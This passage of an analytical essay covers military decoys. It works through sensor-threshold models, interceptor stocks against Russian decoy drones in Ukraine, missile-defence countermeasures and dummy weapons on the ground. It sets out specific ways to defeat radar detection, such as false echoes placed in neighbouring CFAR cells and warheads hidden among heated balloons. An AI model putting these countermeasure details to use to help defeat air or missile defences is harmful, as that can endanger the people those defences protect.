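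Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, limited false attacks over a whole mission instead of for each object. Their simulated munition flies over an area, classifies each object it meets and attacks the first one it flags as a target. In one scenario, the area held ten false targets for every real one. Without a limit, the best setting flagged 51% of the real targets encountered, and the munition attacked a real target in 79% of missions, a false one in 16% and nothing in 5%. With false attacks capped at 10% of missions, the best setting flagged only 29% of real targets, and the munition attacked a real target in 71% of missions and nothing in 19%.

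Such a cap relies on an estimate of how many false targets the area holds. If the enemy puts out ten times as many and the setting stays at 29%, the paper's formula gives a false attack in 57% of missions and a real one in 40%, which makes the cap meaningless.

The team also considered a scenario in which a single target lay near a known position but the munition searched far beyond it, where nearly all the targets were false. With a constant threshold and a 20% cap on false attacks, the chance of hitting the target fell from 62% to under 6%. Switching the sensor off in the outer part of the area worked far better. When the mix of real and false targets was the same everywhere, varying the threshold during the flight improved the result by less than 4%.

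Another policy is the minimax threshold, which minimises the worst expected loss over all possible prevalences. Measure losses against a shooter who makes no mistakes. The expected loss per object is then:

prevalence × miss rate × value of a hit + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The expected loss per object is the same at every prevalence if the threshold makes the miss rate times the value of a hit equal to the false-alarm rate times the cost of a false alarm. Any other threshold does worse at some prevalence. With a d′ of 2 and cost equal to value, this minimax threshold is 1.0 and the loss is 0.16 of a hit per object. It is also the best threshold for an even mix, which is the hardest mix for a shooter who knows the prevalence. On easier mixes, it loses more than necessary. The best threshold for a prevalence of 10% would lose only 0.07 per object, and the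 best for 1% would lose only 0.01.

The guarantee has a more serious weakness against decoys, because it applies to each object and the enemy can add objects. With 1,000 objects the minimax policy loses the equivalent of 159 hits, and with 10,000 it loses 1,587. Holding fire never loses more than the 100 real targets. The table compares the policies by hits minus false alarms, again with 100 targets, a d′ of 2 and equal weight on hits and false alarms.

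| Policy | 100 non-targets | 900 non-targets | 9,900 non-targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold for the true mix | 68 | 30 | 5 |
| Minimax threshold | 68 | −59 | −1,487 |
| False-alarm rate fixed at 1% | 36 | 28 | −62 |
| Best threshold for 900 non-targets | 44 | 30 | −131 |
| Holding fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row is a more useful worst-case policy. For any fixed threshold, extra false objects can only increase the total loss. A sensing side that can estimate an upper limit on their number, perhaps from the enemy's production, can therefore protect itself by choosing the best threshold for that limit. It does worse than necessary if the enemy deploys fewer, and much worse if its estimate is too low.

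### Radars that set their own threshold

Many radars apply the fixed false-alarm policy automatically, using a method that an enemy can exploit. A radar sorts the returning signal into cells by distance, and often by speed as well, and compares the power in each cell with a threshold. The background level changes with the weather, the sea and the terrain. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (Ordean and Garcia, 2022) explains that a fixed threshold would therefore produce too many false alarms in some places and miss objects in others. Constant-false-alarm-rate detection, or CFAR, estimates the background around each cell from its neighbours and adjusts the threshold to match.

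The basic version is cell averaging. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) gives the usual formula for a cell with M neighbours and a desired false-alarm probability P:

threshold = a × (average power in the M neighbouring cells), where a = M × (P^(−1/M) − 1)

The radar leaves out a few "guard" cells next to the one under test, so that a large target does not raise its own threshold. With 16 neighbours and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, an echo must be about 22 times as strong as the average background to exceed the threshold. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, shows that the false-alarm probability then stays constant however strong the background is, if the background's power follows an exponential distribution with the same average power in every cell.

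A false target in a neighbouring cell breaks the second condition. Suppose the background power is 1, a real aircraft returns an echo of 100, and the enemy creates a false echo of 100 in one of the 16 neighbouring cells. The average of the neighbours rises from 1 to 7.2, and the threshold rises from 22 to 158, so the real echo is too weak to count as a detection. The false echo may disappear as well, because the real one is among its own neighbours. In that case, the operator has no sign that anything is wrong. The enemy could create the false echo with a jammer that copies the radar's pulses, or with a physical decoy at the right distance from the real aircraft.

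Simulations confirm the effect. Wilson (1983) of the US Naval Research Laboratory found in *Parametric Study of a Nonsuppressing CFAR Detector* that one large target among the neighbouring cells could completely suppress detection in a conventional design. Weinberg ran a million simulated trials at each signal strength, with 32 neighbouring cells, and found that a strong interfering echo seriously reduced the detection rate of cell averaging. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) derived formulas for the loss from many false targets at once and checked them numerically in *Closed‐form expressions and statistical analysis of constant false alarm rate detection*.

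Ordean and Garcia used off-the-shelf equipment to attack real 77 GHz car radars over the air, without any connection to the radar or feedback from it. They made the radar detect moving objects that did not exist, and they added noise to hide real objects from it. This is good evidence that the attack works outside a simulation, but a car radar is much easier to attack than a military one, which may change its frequency or waveform to make its pulses harder to copy.

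The best-known remedy is ordered-statistic CFAR. The radar ranks the neighbouring cells by power and bases the threshold on one of them, such as the tenth of 16, instead of the average. A few very strong echoes then occupy the top ranks and have little influence on the threshold. Levanon (1988), in *Detection Loss Due to Interfering Targets in Ordered Statistics CFAR*, calculated the signal strength this method requires for a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm probability of one in a million. Without interference, it needed a signal 1.38 decibels stronger than cell averaging did, or about 37% more power. One strong interfering target raised the requirement by 0.48 decibels, three raised it by 1.63, and six raised it by 4.51, nearly tripling the power needed.

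This protection fails once seven of the 16 neighbouring cells contain strong false echoes. The tenth-ranked cell then contains a false echo, and the threshold jumps to about 33 times that echo's power. A designer can choose a lower rank to tolerate more false echoes, but in Levanon's comparison a low rank caused a loss of about 3 decibels in normal operation.

Other remedies censor suspicious cells, leaving them out of the background estimate. Wilson reviewed one earlier scheme that removed every signal above a fixed level and another that removed the largest signals. The second gave good results but needed cumbersome circuits. Wilson's own design divided 24 neighbouring cells into six batches, calculated a threshold from each and declared a detection if the echo exceeded at least four of the six. Without interference, it needed a signal about 1 decibel stronger than the conventional design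 did, but a large target that could blind the conventional design caused it only a minor loss. False echoes in three different batches could still defeat it, because only three low thresholds would remain.

The same contamination occurs without an enemy. *Robust CFAR Detector Based on Truncated Statistics in Multiple-Target Situations* (2016) deals with radar images of crowded harbours, where ships raise the background estimate used to detect other ships. Its method discards outlying values and fits a statistical model to the rest. *CT-CFAR* (2025) combines truncation with a technique for removing sidelobes, the weaker false peaks around strong echoes.

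These remedies stop false echoes from hiding real ones, but they do not help the radar distinguish between the two. Once the threshold is back at its normal level, a strong false echo crosses it just as a real one does. The radar reports both, and the sensing side again has to decide which to shoot at.

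## How decoys use up interceptors and missiles

A defender who cannot tell decoys from armed drones has to shoot at both or risk letting armed ones through. Each interceptor fired at a decoy is unavailable later in the same raid or on another night.

### A model of the stock

Suppose 100 armed drones attack a defender who has 150 interceptors. Each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target (its kill probability), and the defender fires no more than one at each object. On average, the defender destroys 80 drones, lets 20 through and keeps 50 interceptors for the next raid.

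Now the attacker adds 100 decoys that look identical on the defender's sensors. The defender has enough interceptors for only 150 of the 200 objects and picks them at random, so it fires at 75 armed drones and 75 decoys. It destroys 60 of the armed drones. The other 40 get through, and no interceptors remain. In general:

armed drones that get through = armed drones × (1 − kill probability × share of objects engaged)

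The share of objects engaged is 1 if there are enough interceptors for every object. Otherwise, it is the number of interceptors divided by the number of objects.

| Decoys | Share engaged | Armed drones destroyed | Armed drones that get through | Interceptors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 50 | 100% | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 75% | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 200 | 50% | 40 | 60 | 0 |
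| 500 | 25% | 20 | 80 | 0 |

In the table, the first 50 decoys empty the defender's store of interceptors but cause no extra damage that night, so a defender who counted only hits would think the decoys had failed. If another 100 armed drones arrive before resupply, all of them get through. Without the decoys, the defender would have had 50 interceptors left, which would have destroyed 40 of those drones. The table also understates the loss on the first night, because without decoys the defender could have fired spare interceptors at the 20 surviving drones, leaving only four.

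A poor recogniser can still help a defender who is short of interceptors. Suppose 100 armed drones and 100 decoys approach a defender with 150 interceptors, each of which has an 80% chance of destroying its target. Firing at random would destroy 60 armed drones on average. A recogniser that flags 90% of armed drones and 60% of decoys would flag 150 objects, and firing only at those would destroy 72 armed drones. With 200 interceptors, the defender could fire at everything and destroy 80. Firing only at flagged objects would still destroy 72, but it would save 50 interceptors. The best threshold for flagging an object therefore depends on the number of interceptors as well as the mix of objects.

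### Break-even prevalence

As with the identical decoys in the last section, shooting pays only above a break-even prevalence. When a shot can miss, the expected saving is the prevalence of armed drones, multiplied by the kill probability and by the damage an armed drone would do. Setting that equal to the cost of the interceptor gives:

break-even prevalence = interceptor cost / (kill probability × damage prevented)

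Interceptor prices vary widely. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, puts the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $3,000. A modern interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. The table uses round prices, including $4 million for a Patriot-class missile, and assumes a kill probability of 0.8 throughout.

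| Interceptor cost | Break-even if a drone would do $1 million of damage | Break-even if it would do $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |
| $500,000 | 63% | 1.3% |
| $4 million | Never worthwhile | 10% |

In a city the damage is often large, so the break-even prevalence is low. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* reports that Yurii Ihnat of the Ukrainian Air Force said in October 2025 that about 60% of the attacking drones were armed. At that prevalence, a $500,000 missile is worth firing at any drone that would do more than about $1 million of damage if armed. If the damage would be $50 million, the defender should keep firing until decoys outnumber armed drones by 79 to 1. A defender of cities can therefore be right to shoot at everything, even though about 40% of the shots will be at decoys.

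An interceptor's price measures the cost of firing it only if the defender can buy a replacement in time. Otherwise, the cost is the damage the interceptor would have prevented later. Suppose an interceptor, if saved, would have an 80% chance of stopping a ballistic missile that would do $100 million of damage. Firing it now adds $80 million in expected damage later, whatever its price, so it is not worth firing at a drone that would do $50 million of damage, even if the drone is certainly armed.

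### Running out of weapons, money or time

A defender can run out of weapons even when the cost-exchange ratio is in its favour. CSIS judged that Ukraine had kept a favourable ratio against Shaheds, partly by expanding its interceptors and radar networks, but that doing so had depleted its expensive Western interceptors.

Even with enough money, a defender may not be able to refill such a stock quickly. Lockheed Martin can make up to 52 of the Patriot system's PAC-3 missiles a month, while Russia fires more than 100 ballistic missiles a month at Ukraine, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. The company plans to make 166 a month, but not until 2030. Ukrainian crews have responded by learning to destroy a target with one PAC-3 instead of two or three.

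A defender with plenty of interceptors can still have too few launchers or crews when many targets arrive at once. Terzi and Khomovska of the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, argue that against waves of drones, the number of targets a defence can process in a short time is a better measure than its total kills. Suppose ten crews each need two minutes per engagement and every object stays in range for ten minutes, so the crews can engage 50 objects. If 100 armed drones and 100 decoys arrive together, the crews fire at about 25 armed drones and destroy 20. The other 80 get through, although 100 of the 150 interceptors remain unused.

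Faster drones create the same overload without decoys. If drones fly three times as fast, they spend only a third as long in range, and the ten crews manage about 17 engagements instead of 50. This strains the crews as much as tripling the number of objects would, but it does not use up more interceptors. How close together the drones arrive also matters. Welsch reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, a newsletter based on a database of Russian air strikes, that up to 50 drones sometimes arrive within 30 seconds over the Black Sea.

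### Operation False Target

Russia planned its decoys to cause this kind of exhaustion. *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation from November 2024, takes its title from the plan's code name. A person familiar with Russian drone production told the agency that Russia drew up the plan in late 2022 and began making the decoys in 2024. By that autumn, the factory at Alabuga, east of Moscow, was making about 40 unarmed drones a day and 10 armed ones. Some decoys held only rags or foam. A Ukrainian sharpshooter who had shot down about a dozen drones said crews learn what a drone carried only after it falls.

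Engineers sometimes added a silver-painted foam ball to make a drone look larger on radar. This sounds like the Luneburg lens described earlier. The lens is a ball whose material bends radio waves more strongly towards the centre, so that a wave entering the front comes to a focus on the far surface. A metal coating there reflects it back the way it came. For an ideal lens of radius r and a radar of wavelength λ, the echo is as strong as that of a target with this radar cross-section:

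radar cross-section = 4π³r⁴ / λ²

A lens with a radius of 10 centimetres has a cross-section of about 1.2 square metres at a radar wavelength of 10 centimetres, roughly 40 times that of a plain metal ball of the same size. The echo changes with wavelength, so a lens that imitates a Shahed well on one radar may look too bright or too faint on another.

The decoys are also cheap. Frontliner prices a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed-136 at $50,000 to $70,000. In the stock model, 100 Gerberas would cost about $250,000 and let 20 more armed drones through. To get the same result with armed drones alone, the attacker would have to add 60, costing about $3.6 million. A $3,000 interceptor drone removes much of this advantage, because it costs about as much as the decoy it destroys.

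Some decoys can do damage themselves. British officials said that certain models carry up to 5 kilograms of explosive, according to The Washington Times (2024), compared with the usual 50 kilograms on a Shahed. If damage were proportional to the explosive, such a decoy would do $100,000 of damage where a Shahed would do $1 million. It would still be worth shooting down with a $3,000 interceptor, but not with a $500,000 missile. Expected damage therefore matters more to the choice of weapon than whether analysts classify the object as a decoy. Associated Press also describes a decoy with a live camera, which can find Ukraine's air defences and report their position before it crashes, so ignoring it is harmful even if it carries no explosive.

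### How many of the drones are decoys

Estimates of the decoy share have varied with time and method. Sources for the Associated Press' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* estimated that decoys made up more than half of the drones attacking Ukraine in late 2024 and up to 75% of the factory's new output. British officials put the share at up to 60% for November 2024. Kasapoğlu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* gives a lower average of 38% for November 2025.

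*December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 54,538 launches in 2025 and estimates that 59% were armed drones, leaving 41% as decoys. NATO's analysis centre puts decoys at 35%. Official Ukrainian sources began publishing approximate numbers of armed drones only in September 2025. Anokhin's figures for January to August are each exactly 59% of that month's launches, so they are extrapolations. If the share of decoys was still falling after its peak in late 2024, the true share in early 2025 was probably above 41%.

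Russia planned to build about 60,000 armed long-range drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, according to Ukrainian military intelligence figures reported in Litnarovych's *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily*. Decoys would make up 45% of that output. Ukrinform's *Russia increases its defense procurement for various types of Shahed drones* quotes a Ukrainian intelligence official who put Russia's 2026 drone order at more than 100,000, up from about 12,000 in 2024.

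Estimates of actual production differ widely. Litnarovych reports a calculation of 142 drones a day in January 2026, rising to 455 by December. But Ukrinform's *Syrskyi* quotes Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, as saying that Russia was already making more than 400 a day when he described its plans for 2026. The plan works out at about 9,200 drones a month, more than Russia launched even in its record month, May 2026. Welsch counts 7,503 launches that month and Frontliner counts 8,150.

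### Larger raids with lower hit rates

In December 2025, a smaller share of armed drones got through Ukraine's defences during four mass raids than during the rest of the month. If decoys were exhausting the defences during large raids, that share should have been larger. The table compares the four raids, which Anokhin lists separately, with the rest of the month.

| | Drones launched | Armed | Not stopped | Not stopped, per launch | Not stopped, per armed drone |
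|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mass raids | 2,272 | 1,270 | 172 | 8% | 14% |
| Rest of December | 2,859 | 1,795 | 714 | 25% | 40% |

Decoys made up 44% of the drones in the mass raids and 37% in the rest of the month. The mass raids therefore had about a third of the hit rate of the rest of the month, whether the calculation uses all drones or only the armed ones.

Location may explain much of this difference. Anokhin notes that drones do better against places near the front or the border, where they have less distance to fly. The least effective attacks were often large and went deep into Ukraine. To isolate the effect of decoys, an analyst would need to compare raids on the same region that faced similar defences but used different numbers of decoys.

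Better technology also helped Russian drones get through. Anokhin mentions antennas that resist jamming, and cameras and modems that let operators steer the drones in flight. CEPA describes modems that relay signals between drones, so operators can keep control deep inside Ukraine. The share of launches that Ukraine failed to stop rose from about 3% in the first two months of 2025 to 17% in December. Anokhin calls the constant use of many drones the most important cause, but the monthly totals do not separate its effect from that of the new equipment. Decoys made up 42% of launches in both September and October, yet the share that got through was 13% in one month and 19% in the other.

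In Anokhin's table, hits and interceptions add up to the number of launches in every month, so a "hit" is any drone that Ukraine did not stop. Some of these drones may have been decoys or may have missed their targets. The table correctly gives December's hit rate per armed drone as 28.91% (886 hits divided by 3,065 armed drones), while the text gives 28.21%. This rate assumes that every drone that got through was armed, which would mean that Ukraine stopped 71% of the armed drones that month. If decoys and armed drones were equally likely to get through, it stopped 83%.

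Not every interception uses up an interceptor. For November 2025, Kasapoğlu distinguishes 2,939 recorded kills from a claimed total of about 4,560 interceptions. Jamming probably accounts for much of the difference. A jammer can work against many drones without using a missile, so the stock model overestimates how many interceptors decoys use up wherever jamming is effective.

### Faster drones and fewer decoys in 2026

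In the first half of 2026, Ukraine's supply of interceptors grew faster than Russia's raids. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Welsch calculates that Ukraine stopped 91.5% of the 7,503 drones Russia launched in May, even though Frontliner puts the decoy share in large raids that summer at 35% to 40%. The number of drones not intercepted fell from 1,077 in October 2025 to 634 in May, when they struck 458 locations. In the stock model's terms, Ukraine again had enough cheap interceptors to engage nearly every object.

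Russia then switched to faster drones, launching about 350 jet-powered models in June and 1,500 in July. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) describes the main new model, the Geran-4, as roughly three times as fast as the propeller-driven Geran-2. Total launches fell by 15% between June and July, but the interception rate also fell, from 90.1% to 86.8%. Welsch attributes the lower rate mainly to the faster drones. A shortage of suitable interceptors made the problem worse. Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who said the country had a few hundred interceptor drones capable of catching the newest models and needed thousands.

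In *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, Owl Insight (2026) counts 6,421 drones launched by Russia in November, of which Ukraine downed 82%. These figures imply that Ukraine stopped 73% of the jet-powered drones and 89% of the rest. Owl Insight considers it highly likely that few of the drones were decoys, mainly Parodiyas. If so, Russia now relies much less on decoys than its production plan suggested, and decoys cannot explain most of the recent fall in interception rates.

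A single interception rate for all drones hides this change. Ukraine's General Staff said its forces neutralised 83% of more than 1,900 drones between 22 and 28 November, a total that includes Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas (Центр журналистских расследований, *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину*, 2026). *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives separate rates for the same week, 77% for the jets and 91% for all other drones. About 255 jets and 70 other drones got through.

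The combined interception rate depends on the mix of drones, just as a recogniser's accuracy depends on the mix of targets. With the same success against each type, the rate would have been 88% if only a fifth of the drones had been jet-powered. Adding decoys that are easy to shoot down would raise it without preventing any damage. Ukraine intercepted about 55% of the jet-powered drones in September and at least 80% by early December, as Fenbert reported in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, also said that the fighters involved had problems with the supply of air-to-air missiles. F-16s shoot down 40% of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine destroys, so these fast armed drones are using up missiles even without decoys.

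Drones can also succeed indirectly by drawing fire away from missiles. CEPA argues that mixed raids push Ukraine into using its interceptors too early, and Anokhin considers this more important to Russia than the drones' own hits. Welsch's figures for one night offer little support for this. On 2 June 2026, during a raid that included 73 missiles, Ukraine stopped 92% of the drones and 96% of the most common type of cruise missile. It also stopped 33% of the Iskander-M ballistic missiles, compared with 26% of all ballistic missiles in May.

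One night's figures would not show a slower drain on stocks. Ukraine was very short of Patriot missiles by July, but it needed them mainly to stop ballistic missiles, and the US war with Iran had used up a large share of the world's supply. Measuring the decoys' contribution would require knowing how many interceptors of each type Ukraine has fired at them, which Ukraine has good reason to keep secret.

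### Decoys against missile defence in space

For decades before the Gerbera, engineers argued about decoys and interceptor stocks in nuclear missile defence. A long-range missile burns its fuel within a few minutes, and its warhead then coasts through space for about 20 minutes in what is called the midcourse phase. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to hit warheads during this phase. Because space has no air to slow light objects, a decoy balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

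*Countermeasures* (2000), a report by physicists and engineers convened by the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that any country able to build a long-range missile could also defeat a missile defence. In one design, the attacker puts the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon and releases it with many empty ones. Radar waves do not pass through the coating, so the radar detects only balloons. An infrared sensor might detect that the warhead warms its balloon, but the attacker could put small heaters in the empty ones and use different surface coatings to vary their temperatures. Disguising the warhead as a decoy, which the report calls anti-simulation, is usually easier than building decoys that copy the warhead, because the attacker can choose something simple for the warhead to imitate.

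Dean Wilkening, a physicist then at Stanford University, worked out the effect on interceptor numbers in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*. The model sets a strict goal, a chosen probability that no warhead at all gets through. If the defence fires n interceptors at each apparent warhead, then:

chance of stopping one warhead = chance of recognising it × (1 − (1 − kill probability)ⁿ)

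Recognising a warhead means detecting it, tracking it and classifying it correctly. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all W warheads is the chance of stopping one, raised to the power W. For example, if the defence recognises four warheads perfectly and fires two interceptors at each, with a kill probability of 0.8 per shot, it has a 96% chance of stopping each warhead and an 85% chance of stopping all four. This takes eight interceptors. If the attacker adds 16 identical decoys, the defence must fire at 20 objects and needs 40 interceptors, nearly the whole American stock.

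A recogniser could reduce the number of interceptors fired, but any warhead it misses gets through. Suppose it flags 95% of warheads and 25% of decoys. The defence then fires about 16 interceptors instead of 40, but its chance of stopping all four warheads falls from 85% to 69%. If the recogniser flags only 90% of warheads, that chance cannot exceed 66%, however many interceptors the defence has. These figures assume that the recogniser misses each warhead independently, which may be wrong because a disguise that hides one warhead would probably hide the others too.

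The break-even prevalence, the share of objects that must be real for a shot to be worth its cost, is very low. If an interceptor costs $80 million and a warhead would do $100 billion of damage, a shot is worthwhile even when only one object in 1,000 is real. Unless the defence expects another attack, it should keep firing until it runs out, so the number of shots is limited by its stock of interceptors rather than their cost.

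Supporters of missile defence replied that *Countermeasures* made decoys look too easy. A balloon has to inflate and separate correctly in space, and a country with few missile tests might not know whether its decoys worked. Other countries could also observe its tests by radar. In 2000, the Pentagon planned to begin with a system for simple countermeasures and improve it later. But US intelligence had estimated in 1999 that countries such as North Korea could have simple balloon decoys and other countermeasures ready by the time they flight-tested their missiles.

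A committee of the US National Research Council accepted in *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) that a midcourse defence must tell warheads from other objects. But it thought the defence could improve its chances by watching the objects for longer, combining radar with the interceptors' own infrared sensors, and leaving time for a second shot.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which considers a North Korean attack on the United States, is more pessimistic. It points out that even without decoys, the defence has to find the warhead among spent rocket stages, fragments and other debris on the same path. It concludes that most of the main technical problems remain unsolved and that many will probably stay so for at least 15 years.

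In a March 2019 test, the US Missile Defense Agency fired two interceptors at one target. The first destroyed the mock warhead. The second found no other warhead among the remaining objects and hit the one that its software ranked as the next most dangerous. The test was good evidence that the system could choose between objects in space, but much weaker evidence that it could tell a warhead from an enemy's decoys, because the agency had built the target itself and outsiders do not know how closely the other objects resembled a warhead.

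## Dummy weapons on the ground and the false count of kills

A decoy on the ground has to withstand longer inspection than one in the air or in space. A drone can circle it for several minutes, and analysts can compare pictures of the same field taken days apart. But attackers often cannot tell what a strike has destroyed, so a dummy can still mislead them after it has burned.

### What a dummy has to imitate

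Fidelity is how closely a decoy matches the real target on the sensors that observe it. Shape is the easiest property to match. Hémez (2021), in *To Survive, Deceive*, reports that an inflatable T-80 tank made by Inflatech weighs 37 kilograms, and that the best commercial decoys look realistic from as close as 100 metres.

In the 1980s the US Army bought about 1,200 dummy M1 tanks that could also imitate the heat a thermal camera shows. *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys* (Blanks, 1994) describes a flat canvas picture of the tank on an aluminium frame, with bags that a power unit filled with warm air. The crew could choose a setting such as a hot hull with cold tracks. A metal reflector returned radar waves, and rods stood in for the radio antennas. An earlier inflatable model had been less convincing. Its gun barrel drooped in the cool of the morning and evening,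 and observers closer than about 1,000 metres could quickly tell it from a real tank.

Radio and radar emissions are another clue. Dolan (2025), in *Like Moths to a False Flame*, warns that valuable equipment found through its emissions is at severe risk of attack. If real radars transmit regularly, a dummy that never does will stand out. According to the two US officers writing for the Modern War Institute, Ukraine's Patriot units strictly limit their real emissions, so a silent wooden radar stands out less.

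A dummy's surroundings also have to look like those of a real weapon. An older US Army manual on the website of the Federation of American Scientists advises making tracks with real vehicles, scattering rubbish and moving the dummies, because an enemy comparing photographs will notice if nothing moves. Hémez adds that a dummy should be camouflaged, but not too well. In Ukraine, a team stays near each fake Patriot to reposition its parts. The team also tends to the dummy after a strike, which makes the Russians more confident that they hit a real one.

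### The worst sensor the enemy will act on

A dummy has to fool only the sensors that observe it before the attacker decides to shoot. Suppose a dummy passes for a launcher 80% of the time on a drone's video camera and 30% of the time on a thermal camera. If the attacker shoots only when both images appear to show a launcher, and the errors are independent, the dummy succeeds 24% of the time. If the attacker has only the video, it succeeds 80% of the time. The deceiving side can therefore improve its odds by adding a heater to the dummy or by shooting down the drones that carry thermal cameras.

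Ukraine benefits from the second effect. The two officers describe its Patriot decoys as "medium fidelity" and made of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. Russia's best surveillance drones are vulnerable to air defences, and jamming is heavy, so both sides rely on cheap drones with low-resolution video. Closer study of the footage can expose a decoy, but by then the real unit may have fired or moved. A dummy therefore only has to fool the worst sensor on which the enemy is willing to base a strike.

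That standard depends on the enemy's equipment. In a 1987 NATO exercise, a helicopter pilot hovering 200 metres from an American canvas tank reported it as real and never found the actual tanks nearby, according to The Diplomat's *Deception Is Key to Chinese Military Strategies* (2020). A small drone directly overhead would see the same flat dummy edge-on. The officers argue that medium-fidelity decoys would also work against an enemy with better sensors than Russia's, because jamming and a shortage of analysts would still slow that enemy down. They want the US Army to adopt such decoys, and their evidence comes from Ukraine, so their claim about better-equipped enemies is plausible but untested.

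### A few good dummies or many poor ones

For a fixed budget, the number of false alarms depends on how often the enemy flags each dummy and on what each dummy costs:

expected false alarms = budget × (chance of being flagged / cost per dummy)

Hémez says a dummy tank that imitates several signatures costs between €30,000 and €150,000. The table compares the two ends of that range for a budget of €1.5 million, using invented chances of being flagged.

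| | 50 dummies at €30,000 | 10 dummies at €150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being flagged on poor video | 60% | 90% |
| False alarms on poor video | 30 | 9 |
| Chance of being flagged on video and thermal together | 5% | 60% |
| False alarms on video and thermal together | 2.5 | 6 |

The better dummy costs five times as much, so it is worth buying only if it fools the enemy more than five times as often. That is impossible if the cheap one already fools the enemy more than 20% of the time.

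A decoy's cost should include transport, people and time. Blanks, who commanded a tank company, recalls that most fellow commanders kept their canvas tanks sealed in the supply room. The manufacturer had designed the decoys to be portable after hearing informally that commanders would reject any that did not fit on a tank's storage rack.

The formula also treats each dummy separately, although 50 identical dummies share the same flaws. Once the enemy learns to recognise one, all of them are less likely to be flagged. Hémez also warns that an enemy who spots a dummy will search harder for the real weapon, so poor dummies placed close to real equipment can be worse than none.

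Blanks reports a scenario from Janus, a US Army combat simulation, in which two American companies with 28 tanks defended against a Soviet-style regiment. Averaged over 41 runs, the defenders lost 16.4 tanks without decoys and 13.4 with 28 decoys, or 18% fewer. The attackers fired about 63 shots in both cases, so the decoys apparently diverted some shots from real tanks. If the shots had been split evenly between tanks and decoys, losses would have fallen by about half.

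In another set of runs, losses were 23.0 tanks with one decoy per tank, 22.8 with one and a half, and 30.0 with four. Hémez attributes the last result to so many decoys making the deception more obvious, but the simulated attackers could recognise a decoy only after six hits or from within 500 metres, however many there were. They also fired 76 shots instead of 55, and the extra shots may have hit more real tanks. The average loss of 30 exceeds the 28 tanks in the first scenario, so the two sets of runs must have differed in the force used or in how losses were counted. The decoys' fidelity was also an assumption in Janus, so the simulation cannot show how good a dummy needs to be.

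### Dummies in the war in Ukraine

In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS launchers. The decoys drew at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles in a few weeks, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Portland Press Herald. The number comes from an anonymous senior Ukrainian official, whose government had an interest in making Russian targeting look foolish. The Post's reporters saw photographs of the replicas, which confirm that they existed but not how many missiles they drew.

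Inflatable dummies followed. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* reports that Ukraine is believed to buy many decoys from Inflatech and from Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company. Neither the companies nor the military has disclosed how many are in use, so the number of Czech inflatables produced does not show how many decoys Russian drones encounter.

Russia buys inflatables from China. 24 Канал's *Россия закупает в Китае надувные макеты танков и самолетов* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the Telegraph, reports imports of at least $120 million since February 2022 under a customs code that suppliers of inflatable structures use, though the code also covers swimming pools and sports equipment. It says Chinese factories undercut Rusbal, the Russian company that had supplied the defence ministry, and delivered faster. Udinmwen's *From inflatable Chinese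 jets to fake F-16s* (2026) puts the price of an inflatable jet or tank at a few hundred dollars. At $500 each, $120 million would buy 240,000, which suggests that much of the money was spent on other goods. UNITED24 Media reports inflatable Russian jets at northern airfields and fake T-72 tanks in Ukraine, but gives no totals.

Some dummies work because the searchers already know that a real weapon is nearby. In December 2026 Defense Express published an account from Ukraine's 42nd Brigade of a dummy Kozerog launcher that Russian troops had left in plain view. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone crews search the area for the weapon responsible. They may find the dummy first, while the real position is hidden close by. Because the incoming fire has given them reason to expect a real launcher, they may accept a poorer copy than they would on a routine patrol. The brigade recognized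 this dummy as a fake, so its account illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

### When a destroyed dummy counts as a kill

Suppose an enemy starts with 100 launchers and 100 dummies. The attacker knows the number of launchers but cannot tell them from dummies, and it destroys 60 objects in each round of strikes. On average half are real, but the attacker records all of them as launchers.

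| | Launchers recorded as destroyed | Launchers actually destroyed | Launchers believed to remain | Launchers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round one | 60 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| After round two | 120 | 60 | None | 40 |

Nothing in the record looks wrong after the first round. After the second, the attacker has recorded more kills than there were launchers, the first clear sign of a mistake. An attacker that did not know how many launchers there were at the start would not have this warning.

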